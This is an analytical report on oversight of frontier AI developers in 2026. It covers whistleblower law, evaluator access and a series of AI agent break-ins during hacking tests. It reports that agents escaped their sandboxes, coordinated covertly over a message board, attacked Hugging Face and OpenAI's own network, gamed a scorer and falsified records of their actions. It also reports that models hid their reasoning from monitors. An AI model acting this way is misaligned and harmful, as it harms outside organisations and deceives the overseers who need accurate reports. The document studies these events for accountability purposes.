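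Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026 and wrote on X that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he said executives and senior researchers expressed this fear privately but chose milder words for the press. He also urged other staff to rethink their work.

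Coxon was fairly junior, and according to KEYT, his post gained attention after Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly backed it. Coxon's departure made his warning news, and a colleague who had stayed could confirm it from inside. Hirschman described a similar effect in a later essay on East Germany, where the flight of thousands of citizens in 1989 encouraged those who stayed to protest.

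Within days, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed pacing. One resignation should not get all the credit, since Altman had already said in July that he had discussed with the White House the need to slow down. Fortune (2026) also attributed both companies' pauses in training partly to the July petition, which people had signed without leaving their jobs.

Some researchers leave developers for organisations that test their models. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. METR has since hired Greenblatt from Redwood Research, which is not a developer. Evaluators who have worked at a developer know what to ask for, but they still have a professional interest in good relations with the companies that grant access.

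On 24 November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources who thought the gap between what models can do and what people can control was widening. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, they said some unreleased models had hidden their reasoning or produced misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. Some wanted to stop training new models, while others thought the problems could be fixed. Some feared executives would put profit before safety. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company might hold back releases even at a cost, and that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases.

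The two dozen sources are a small, self-selected part of two large workforces, and readers can't tell how many of them had seen the behaviour themselves. The report does show that some insiders were still willing to talk to a journalist anonymously eight weeks after the firings. It is also somewhat more credible because its sources come from two companies with separate models and management. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* reported that Representative Greg Casar called for the public to hear from the employees directly. They would need some assurance that they could testify without losing their jobs.

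### What the law protects

American law only partly protects safety staff who speak out. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of frontier models from punishing certain employees for reporting a danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or someone inside the company with the power to act. The danger must be "specific and substantial" and arise from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy $1 billion of property. The definition includes a model that evades its developer's control. Employees may also report violations of SB 53 itself, and the largest developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for reports.

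SB 53 covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. This leaves out contractors and engineers who notice strange behaviour while training a model for another purpose. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed who could qualify. An older California law protects employees more generally, but mainly when they report illegal conduct.

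The three researchers probably had the kind of job SB 53 covers. The law still wouldn't cover their conversations with METR, because an outside evaluator isn't on the list of people to whom employees may report. A worry that a new design will make future models harder to monitor may also be too general to count as a specific danger.

European law covers more people. Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. It protects contractors, former staff and job applicants as well as employees. It also protects people who go public if the authorities failed to act on a report or the danger to the public is imminent. But the report must concern a breach of the law, and it is doubtful that a European court could do much for an employee in San Francisco. OpenAI and Anthropic have also signed an EU code of practice in which developers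 promise not to retaliate against staff who tell the authorities about serious risks from their models.

In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate. The bill would protect current and former employees and contractors of any company who report a breach of federal law, a security weakness that might let someone steal an advanced AI system, or a failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The problem would not have to be illegal, and the person reporting it would need only a reasonable belief that it exists. Protected reports could go to regulators, law enforcement, members of Congress, or a supervisor or colleague with authority to deal with the problem.

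Someone fired for such a report would complain to the Department of Labor, and could take the case to a jury in federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. An employee who won would get the job back, twice the lost pay with interest, and compensation. Staff could not sign these rights away or be made to go to private arbitration first. The bill borrows its burden of proof from a law on airline whistleblowers. The employee would have to show that the report contributed to the dismissal, and the employer would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired the person anyway.

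That rule would matter in a case like OpenAI's, where both a breach of policy and a safety complaint may have played a part. The company would have to give and defend its reasons. But the bill would protect only what the three told their managers, and perhaps not all of that. Like SB 53, it doesn't cover reports to an evaluator or a journalist. It is also slow for this industry, since a developer may replace the model in question before the department's 180 days are up.

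Sayidali and colleagues call the bill the strongest of the federal proposals, though they think it still misses some of the pressures that keep AI staff quiet. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reported in November that the bill was still pending. If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

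Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that a separate federal package, if passed, would also replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with national rules. If the final version had weaker protection for whistleblowers, staff in California could lose some of the protection they have now.

### Organising together

Astral Codex Ten proposes that safety-minded staff organise. American labour law protects two or more employees who act together over their working conditions, even without a recognised union. Some safety issues, such as the size of a company's safety team, are also workplace issues. The law offers less protection on other safety issues, but the blog argues that a company could hardly risk firing a dozen of its best researchers at once.

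Staff at different companies could also coordinate. If OpenAI's managers said they had to build a heavily looped model because Anthropic would otherwise do it first, OpenAI's researchers could refuse and ask their counterparts at Anthropic to do the same. Neither company would then have to fear the other. According to the blog, however, such a deal might be on the edge of what the law allows, and Meta or the Chinese developer DeepSeek could still build the model. Labour law also excludes supervisors, who may include the senior researchers with the most influence.

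### If there were no rival to join

All this activity takes place while several companies compete for researchers. Suppose one company or government controlled all frontier AI.

Leike could leave OpenAI for Anthropic and continue similar research, and California, where most of the leading developers are based, doesn't let employers hold staff to noncompete agreements. If a single controller had all the best models, a researcher who left would have to work on older or weaker ones, or on something else. The researcher might join an outside evaluator, but the controller could refuse to work with evaluators that hired its critics.

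Staff would also lose much of their bargaining power. In 2025 Meta offered some researchers up to $300 million over four years, and at least ten of its largest offers reportedly went to people at OpenAI (The Decoder, *Meta hires two more leading OpenAI researchers for its superalignment team*, 2025). A researcher with more ordinary pay might earn $1 million a year and have a rival willing to pay her $900,000, so quitting would cost her $100,000 a year. If there were only one frontier project and the best job outside it paid $200,000, her employer would know that quitting would cost her $800,000 a year.

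Employees' bargaining power does not always help people who want more oversight. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. About 95% of the staff signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. He returned within days. The threat worked because Microsoft had offered to hire all of them, and the staff used it to defeat the board responsible for supervising him.

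A public resignation would still have some value if the press were free. It might even be more convincing, because resigning would mean giving up more, just as Kokotajlo was easier to believe because he was willing to lose his shares. But fewer people would resign, and no one at a rival developer could say whether they had seen the same problem. If the project were classified, someone in Coxon's position could not legally describe what had alarmed him.

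If power over AI were concentrated, departing researchers would no longer threaten their former employer by taking their skills to a competitor. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, partly because of disagreements about safety, and built one of its strongest rivals. A company that drives away good people today can expect to compete with them later. The drawback of such departures is that another developer joins the race, which may put pressure on all of them to hurry.

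Hirschman's railway example suggests that having no rival employers could have a benefit. Safety researchers who can't move to a rival may stay and argue, instead of leaving the company to people who are less worried. The departures from OpenAI in 2024 give this some support, since the company lost many of its most experienced internal critics. But without rivals, an employee could no longer leave for a comparable job, and her employer could still fire her. Her complaints would be more valuable to the public, because fewer people could make them, but also riskier for her.

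A state-run AI project could respond to a strike by firing its researchers, if it could find replacements, as the US government did with air traffic controllers in 1981. About 13,000 controllers went on strike that August, partly over long hours and stress. They were federal employees, who may not legally strike, and the government was almost the only employer that needed their skills. President Reagan fired more than 11,000 of them and banned them from being rehired. The ban lasted until 1993. The government kept aircraft flying with supervisors, military controllers and staff who had not joined the strike.

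### Replacing the researchers

Reagan still needed thousands of people to direct aircraft, and training new ones took years. An AI developer may be able to replace many of its researchers with copies of its own models. Astral Codex Ten warns that staff could start becoming obsolete as soon as 2027, and urges them to act while companies still need them. That date is a guess, but their bargaining power will shrink long before the last researcher leaves, because a strike does little damage if AI systems can continue most of the research.

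Fewer people would also see a fault in the first place. Suppose, to use invented figures, that each person who knows about a dangerous fault has a 1% chance of reporting it outside the company. If 500 people know, the chance that at least one reports it is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99%.

If only 20 people know, it is about 18%. The calculation treats their decisions as independent, which is too optimistic if everyone has just watched the same colleagues lose their jobs.

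A developer could instruct its AI workers to report faults to an outside body, and they would have no shares or careers to protect. But the developer also controls their training, so a leader who disliked their reports could have them trained to stop reporting. AI workers that are copies of the model they are supposed to report on may also share its fault.

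## The AI agent break-ins of 2026: who noticed and who disclosed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that can use a computer and work through many steps on its own. Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did, although OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble since May. By the end of September, Anthropic, Meta and Google had also acknowledged that their models had broken into real companies during tests.

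### Warnings before the attack

The agents were taking a test of hacking skill in an environment that OpenAI had tried to seal off from the internet. OpenAI's technical report on the incident lists several earlier warnings. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board to communicate with other agents, and saw agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to agents in a hacking test and found a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, another alert led responders to a serious compromise of an internal system. They took the system offline and made repairs. When hacking tests resumed on 7 July, the leaders in charge of incident response still did not know how important the message board was.

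OpenAI's staff therefore noticed parts of the problem at least three times between late May and early July. As with the two hijackers in San Diego, nobody connected these observations in time.

The delay also affected the models. The agents that set up the July message board had trained while an earlier board and unintended internet access were available. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded models for using unintended methods like these. Delay can make such a fault worse because a model still in training can learn to exploit it, whereas a badly designed control rod stays the same while engineers ignore it.

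### From the break-in to OpenAI's announcement

The agents broke into Hugging Face between Saturday 11 July and Monday 13 July. Its monitoring, which uses language models to sort alerts, flagged the attack, and the company cut off the intruders' access on the 13th. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents but could not identify the model behind it. The company also reported the attack to the police.

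OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer that wanted to know whether its data was safe. On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring tool raised another alert, because agents were attacking OpenAI's network. The following day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and warned Hugging Face. It had already replaced two of these credentials after its own investigation, which had also found the name of an OpenAI server. The two companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident, and OpenAI announced this on 21 July.

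In that announcement, OpenAI (2026) said its security team had discovered the activity internally. This is true of the 19 July alert, but the attack on OpenAI's own network triggered that alert, not the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have learned of its role only when Hugging Face followed up on the server name.

### What the outside investigators found

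OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research examine its records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) was published on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own report. It found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack, and many of these recognised that it was outside their task but joined in anyway. OpenAI's main technical contact for the inquiry was one of the three safety researchers it dismissed in October.

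OpenAI had said in July that the agents were trying to get the test's solutions, but Wijk and colleagues thought they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40% of its tasks cannot be solved as intended. Agents stuck on such tasks soon found a way to produce the right answers by cheating, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had got them, a check OpenAI had not set up.

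The right fix depends on the agents' motive. OpenAI could keep the answers out of reach if the agents only wanted those, but agents willing to go to these lengths to mislead a scorer might try to mislead other oversight too. Some had already begun to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained false entries, all of which seemed to be small trials. The investigators found no large-scale falsification but could not rule it out. This is a real example of a fault corrupting the evidence about itself, although the agents' written reasoning suggests they were trying to fool the scorer rather than people.

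The count of agents is fairly reliable. The investigators traced a random sample of 100 messages and concluded that their records covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity. Their view of the motive is less certain, because it depends on interpreting over a thousand very long transcripts in six days. They left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also one of the two models involved in the attack. They found mistakes in its work and said they could not rule out that it had lied to them.

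### The limits of the inquiry

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues say the period formally began on 26 June, but nearly all the records they read dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions. Six closely resembled ones METR had already published, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. The inquiry excluded the warnings in May, the later attack on OpenAI's own network, the company's response and its planned fixes. It also excluded the question of how training had produced the behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR had called for independent investigations to cover that question and to assess whether a developer's planned fixes would work.

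The account of the missed warnings therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI. The company deserves some credit for publishing such an embarrassing account. But outsiders have not checked whether the list of warnings is complete or who decided to let the tests continue.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the investigators' report, and it limited them to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The investigators could not run the main model, which OpenAI had also made unavailable to its own researchers. During the two-day visit they had originally planned, they worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. When they pointed out gaps, OpenAI could have refused to help, but it invited them back twice and eventually gave them about 1,300 transcripts.

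The investigators took no payment, though they used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits. They acknowledged worrying that companies might stop inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and said this had affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stood by their conclusions. Readers cannot tell what the investigators would have written if they had not needed OpenAI's goodwill.

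### Anthropic, Meta and Google

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began reviewing records of 141,006 of its test runs. By the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had broken into real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that a misunderstanding with Irregular, a company that helps developers test their models, had left the tests connected to the internet. Anthropic had told the models they were offline.

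Anthropic notified the victims on 27 July and the public on 30 July. The two victims it managed to reach had not noticed anything. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic would not name the organisations. In one incident, a model published harmful software in a public code library. The library's automatic checks removed it after about an hour, but apparently nobody traced it to Anthropic.

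Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because the models had reason to think their targets were simulated. This fits much of what happened, but one model continued its attack after recognising that the target was real. In September the company disclosed a fourth case.

Meta's case became public through a report in The Information, which cited people familiar with the matter. It said Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into a company and changed its internal systems during a test with Irregular. Fortune (2026) says Meta then confirmed the incident, and Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) dates Meta's statement to 5 August. Huo (2026), in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, called the statement brief and vague.

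In September, after a newspaper report, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during a test in May. The software developer Willison (2026) notes that Irregular had run that test as well.

### Who noticed first

The table below shows the delay from the start of each event to its public disclosure. Where only the month is known, it shows the shortest and longest possible delays.

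| Case | Date of event | First to notice | What prompted disclosure | Who disclosed it | Delay in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI's agents) | 11–13 July | Hugging Face | Hugging Face's own detection | Hugging Face, 16 July; OpenAI admitted its role on 21 July | 5 to the first disclosure, 10 to OpenAI's |
| Three organisations (Anthropic's models) | Earliest in April | Anthropic, 24 July | OpenAI's announcement | Anthropic, 30 July | 91–120 for the earliest |
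| Unnamed company (Meta's model) | Unknown | Unknown | Press report | The Information, then Meta, 5 August | Unknown |
| Three companies (Google's model) | May | Unknown | Newspaper report | A newspaper, then Google, September | 96–147 |
| Australian Medicare portal | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The totals exclude the Medicare row because it has no details. Of the other four cases, one came to light through the victim, one through a developer's internal review, two through the press and none through an outside tester. Outside testers do sometimes report misbehaviour. Wijk and colleagues cite an incident report by Britain's AI Security Institute about agents misbehaving in its cyber tests. But Anthropic, Meta and Google all relied on the same contractor, Irregular, in their tests, so all three could miss a problem that Irregular missed. In Anthropic's case, Irregular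 was unaware that the models could reach the internet.

The four cases involved eight breached organisations. Hugging Face is the only one known to have noticed for itself.

Anthropic says it reviewed its records because of OpenAI's disclosure. It is not known whether Meta or Google did the same. Anthropic told Irregular about its findings on 27 July, and Irregular began its own investigation. That investigation may have uncovered the other two cases, but this is a guess.

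Anthropic would have been unlikely to find its incidents through routine spot checks. The three incidents involved only six of the 141,006 runs. If a reviewer had read 100 runs chosen at random, the chance of including at least one of the six would have been

1 − (1 − 100/141,006)⁶ ≈ 0.4%.

The reviewer would have had to read more than 15,000 to have an even chance. Anthropic found the runs within two days because it knew from OpenAI's announcement what to look for.

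The table cannot show how common such break-ins are, because nobody can list the undisclosed ones. It also tends to understate the delays, since the slowest cases are not yet public. If an October break-in took as long to surface as Google's did, the public would not hear of it until at least January 2027. A developer that searches its records carefully and publishes what it finds may look worse than one that does neither. Break-ins are also easier to discover than many other faults, because they have a victim who might notice. A model that quietly gave bad research advice might leave no one with a reason to complain.

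### If the developer had controlled everyone else

Suppose the developer in each case had also controlled the victim, the press and the regulator.

Hugging Face's engineers would still have noticed the attack on their systems. OpenAI might even have found the cause sooner, because both sets of investigators would have worked for it. OpenAI would probably also have stopped the tests, since by 19 July the agents had taken control of part of its own cloud systems. But it could have kept the incident secret, leaving METR with nothing to investigate and Anthropic with no announcement to learn from.

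Hugging Face also needed AI that the developer of the attacking agents did not control. Its staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The staff instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run on their own computers. If one developer had controlled every capable model, Hugging Face would have needed that developer's permission to use AI to investigate the developer's own agents.

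If there had been only one AI developer, Anthropic's incidents would probably have stayed hidden for longer. The victims Anthropic reached had noticed nothing, and no rival's announcement would have prompted a review. A sole developer might still have searched all its test records after discovering the Hugging Face attack, but it alone would have decided whether to tell the victims.

In the Meta and Google cases, somebody evidently knew about the break-ins before the press did, so controlling the press would have prevented publication but not detection. Each company could still have fixed its own tests, but a developer unaware of Irregular's problem would have lost a chance to hear of it.

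Nobody can say how the Medicare case would have gone. But Medicare is a public health insurance scheme, so if the Australian government had also developed the agent, it would already have controlled the victim.

No case in the table is known to have come to light through a regulator, though officials acted afterwards. On 7 August the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) published a letter calling for federal testing standards and disclosure obligations. Later that month, according to Axios, Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena, and other states asked it to preserve documents. A developer that controlled the regulators could have prevented these demands. The demands may be the only way for outsiders to examine how OpenAI handled the warnings in May, which it kept out of METR's inquiry.

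## Outside testers and rival developers: what they can see and publish

The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in could examine only what OpenAI agreed to show them. Most outside testers see less. They receive a model, run their tests and never meet the people who trained it, and very few can make an unwilling developer cooperate. Testers can still find faults this way. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two testing partners had identified incidents in which its models went beyond the intended limits of a test. What a tester can find depends on its access and on who chooses its questions, and the public learns what it found only if the tester is allowed to publish.

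### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

An *embedded evaluator* is an outside tester who works inside a developer, with access to its internal systems and staff. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed such evaluators in a September 2026 essay, and Anthropic pledged to bring them in. On 12 September Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. He said the evaluators would have "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

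Anthropic announced its agreement with the outside evaluator METR in mid-October. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architectures. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, but METR may publicly dispute them without revealing the redacted information. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to METR's team as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks.

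No other evaluator has this much access to Anthropic. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter, on chemical and biological weapons, of the company's August risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic plans an intermediate level of access for evaluators who would see more than SecureBio does and could publish without approval.

Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the examiners whom regulators place permanently in large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that large banks get whole teams of examiners. He thinks six people would spend most of their time keeping up with Anthropic's internal documents. Bank examiners also have legal authority, so a bank can't send them away, whereas Anthropic presumably could decline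 to renew its agreement with METR.

OpenAI had already tried something similar that summer, when one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research examined how it monitors its agents from 21 July to 11 August. They could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They had escorts on site, and their OpenAI-issued devices never left the premises. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary on 22 October. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers could not disclose the redacted material on their own. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. The need to repair a security flaw is a good reason to delay publication,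 but it doesn't explain why the researchers couldn't disclose the redactions.

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators. The newsletter thezvi quotes the terms that OpenAI and the evaluators announced.

| Evaluator | What it examines | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, which tests models for deception | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Two reports, subject to redaction of confidential information |
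| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Its findings, subject to redaction of confidential information |
| Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models | Training runs, to find and fix problems | Lessons from the work, which is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Its findings, except results on models that only OpenAI uses |

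Apollo is sending six people for four months, while Transluce has six weeks. OpenAI cannot ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, although Apollo can say publicly that OpenAI declined to confirm something. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

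Critics say this is far from what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read Slack, where OpenAI's staff discuss their work. METR had proposed a broader survey of misalignment than OpenAI agreed to. thezvi points out that none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, but welcomes the agreements as a start and considers all four credible. Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly.

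OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. The company says it must balance deep access with security and confidentiality, and developers also worry that evaluators could take secrets to a rival. The security concern is reasonable, as METR's *Updates* mentions two incidents in 2026 in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

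METR may not need access to Slack to find out whether one training run produced misaligned behaviour. But OpenAI's staff anticipated parts of the July break-in at least three times, and an evaluator studying a single training run would have had little reason to read their discussions.

### Government testers

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has no legal power to demand a model, so it tests what developers agree to provide. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network in three of ten attempts. Anthropic had released that model only to selected organisations, so most independent researchers could not have run the test. The test measured what the model could do and gave little evidence about whether it had goals Anthropic didn't intend.

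AISI's access was less useful with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with the model's protections against misuse for hacking and that its outside testers had confirmed the fix. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI could not run the tests it needed to verify the final version. AISI had no power to delay the release, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's account.

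The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also tests models by agreement. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI reported that it had given the US and British institutes early versions of its o3 model. The American testers looked at the model's skills in hacking and biology.

CAISI doesn't need anyone's agreement to test models that developers let the public download. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions that distracted them from their task. The commerce secretary, whose department runs CAISI, cited the evaluation as proof that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. A government has more to gain from publicising faults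 in a foreign rival's model than in one its own army uses, though that doesn't make the result wrong.

The European Commission has much stronger powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, and if these don't settle whether a developer has complied, it can test the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access to source code, require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act excludes AI used solely for military, defence or national security purposes. It also mainly covers models that developers offer in Europe, so a developer that kept its best model for its own use might avoid inspection.

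American states can compel developers too, usually through the courts. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, says state attorneys general obtained commitments on safety decisions from OpenAI when it restructured. In November California sued the company. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Attorney General Rob Bonta said the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI can contest this claim, but a judge could order it to hand over the internal messages that its embedded evaluators can't read.

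### When rivals test each other

In early summer 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each used their own tests to check the other's public models for misalignment, with some outer safeguards switched off, and they published the results on the same day in August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half, which looked at whether models flattered users, tried to preserve themselves, helped with misuse or could undermine safety tests. OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini behaved at least as well overall as Anthropic's own models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse. Every model except o3 showed some tendency to flatter users.

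OpenAI found that Claude models were good at prioritizing the right instructions when instructions conflicted, but worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Claude models often declined to answer factual questions, while OpenAI's models answered more but made more mistakes, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Test Each Other's AI Models*.

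Both companies published results that made their own models look worse than the competitor's, which is some evidence of good faith. But neither saw the other's training data or unreleased models. They tested only released models, which other outsiders can also test. The exercise was useful mainly because each team ran tests the other had not designed.

A developer can also learn a good deal by buying access to a competitor's product. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes tests, developed with Apollo, to detect models that pretend to be aligned while pursuing another goal. The tests found behaviour consistent with this in models from several developers. Engineers who use a competitor's coding assistant every day may also notice failures that no test was looking for, but they can't see whether the competitor knew about the failures or how its next model behaves.

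The competitor can also withdraw this access. In August 2025, the same month the joint results appeared, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude because OpenAI's staff had allegedly broken Anthropic's terms of service, which forbid customers from using Claude to build competing products. Anthropic said it would still let OpenAI test Claude for safety, but it could decide what counted as a safety test.

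Suppose a developer discovers a fault in a competitor's model and has to decide whether to publish. It gains 10 if only the competitor's model has the fault, and loses 10 if its own model turns out to have it too. Either way, publication costs it 2, because legislators respond with stricter rules for everyone. (The figures are invented.) If *s* is the probability that its own model shares the fault, its expected gain is

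10(1 − s) − 10s − 2 = 8 − 20s.

It publishes only if *s* is below 0.4. Rivals would therefore expose a competitor's carelessness fairly readily but tend to keep quiet about a fault from methods they all use.

Some developers say they want stricter rules, and if so, publication would harm them less. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that in June 2026 Amodei called for mandatory outside testing and for a government agency able to block or withdraw dangerous models. Anthropic had already supported state transparency laws. Large developers can afford compliance more easily than small ones, so a large developer may support regulation partly for its own benefit. Even then, it would have reason to avoid publicity about a fault in its own model.

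### Who pays, and who can end the access

METR relies on donations and raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. It can therefore pay its staff even if a developer dislikes its conclusions. Anthropic requires embedded evaluators to be independent, so they cannot own its shares or take its funding, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*.

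Other connections are harder to judge. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, which belongs to Accenture, a consultancy with a business helping clients use Claude. thezvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but a company that might one day sell itself to a developer has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

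Access matters more than money, because even a well-funded evaluator has nothing to test if the developer shuts it out. The developer may also choose which evidence to present. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it judged whether the evidence was clear and supported the company's claims. METR acknowledged in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that it did not review whether Anthropic had been right to leave some non-public evidence out of the report.

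An evaluator is in a stronger position when it works with several developers. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. METR wrote a private report for each company. Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* says the companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control. If one of the four had refused, METR could have published a report on the other three, and the refusal would have been conspicuous.

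With a single developer, the same refusal would end METR's work on frontier models. Its staff would know this when wording a criticism, just as the investigators of the Hugging Face break-in worried that companies might stop inviting outsiders in. Customers and university researchers could still test the released version of the developer's best model if it sold one. If it kept the model to itself, outsiders would need a court or regulator that could force it to let them in.

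A government that depends on a model has its own reasons to avoid bad news about it. Its testers might work for a minister who has promised the army that the model is ready, much as NASA's safety staff got their funding from the activities they were checking. The government can also pressure the developer.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 shows how strong that pressure can be. When Anthropic refused to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, Amodei told officials by email that the limits came from the company's knowledge of how its models fail. The dispute was partly about a developer's warning that its product was not reliable enough for a particular job.

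According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" on 24 February but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to give in. If it didn't, he said, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

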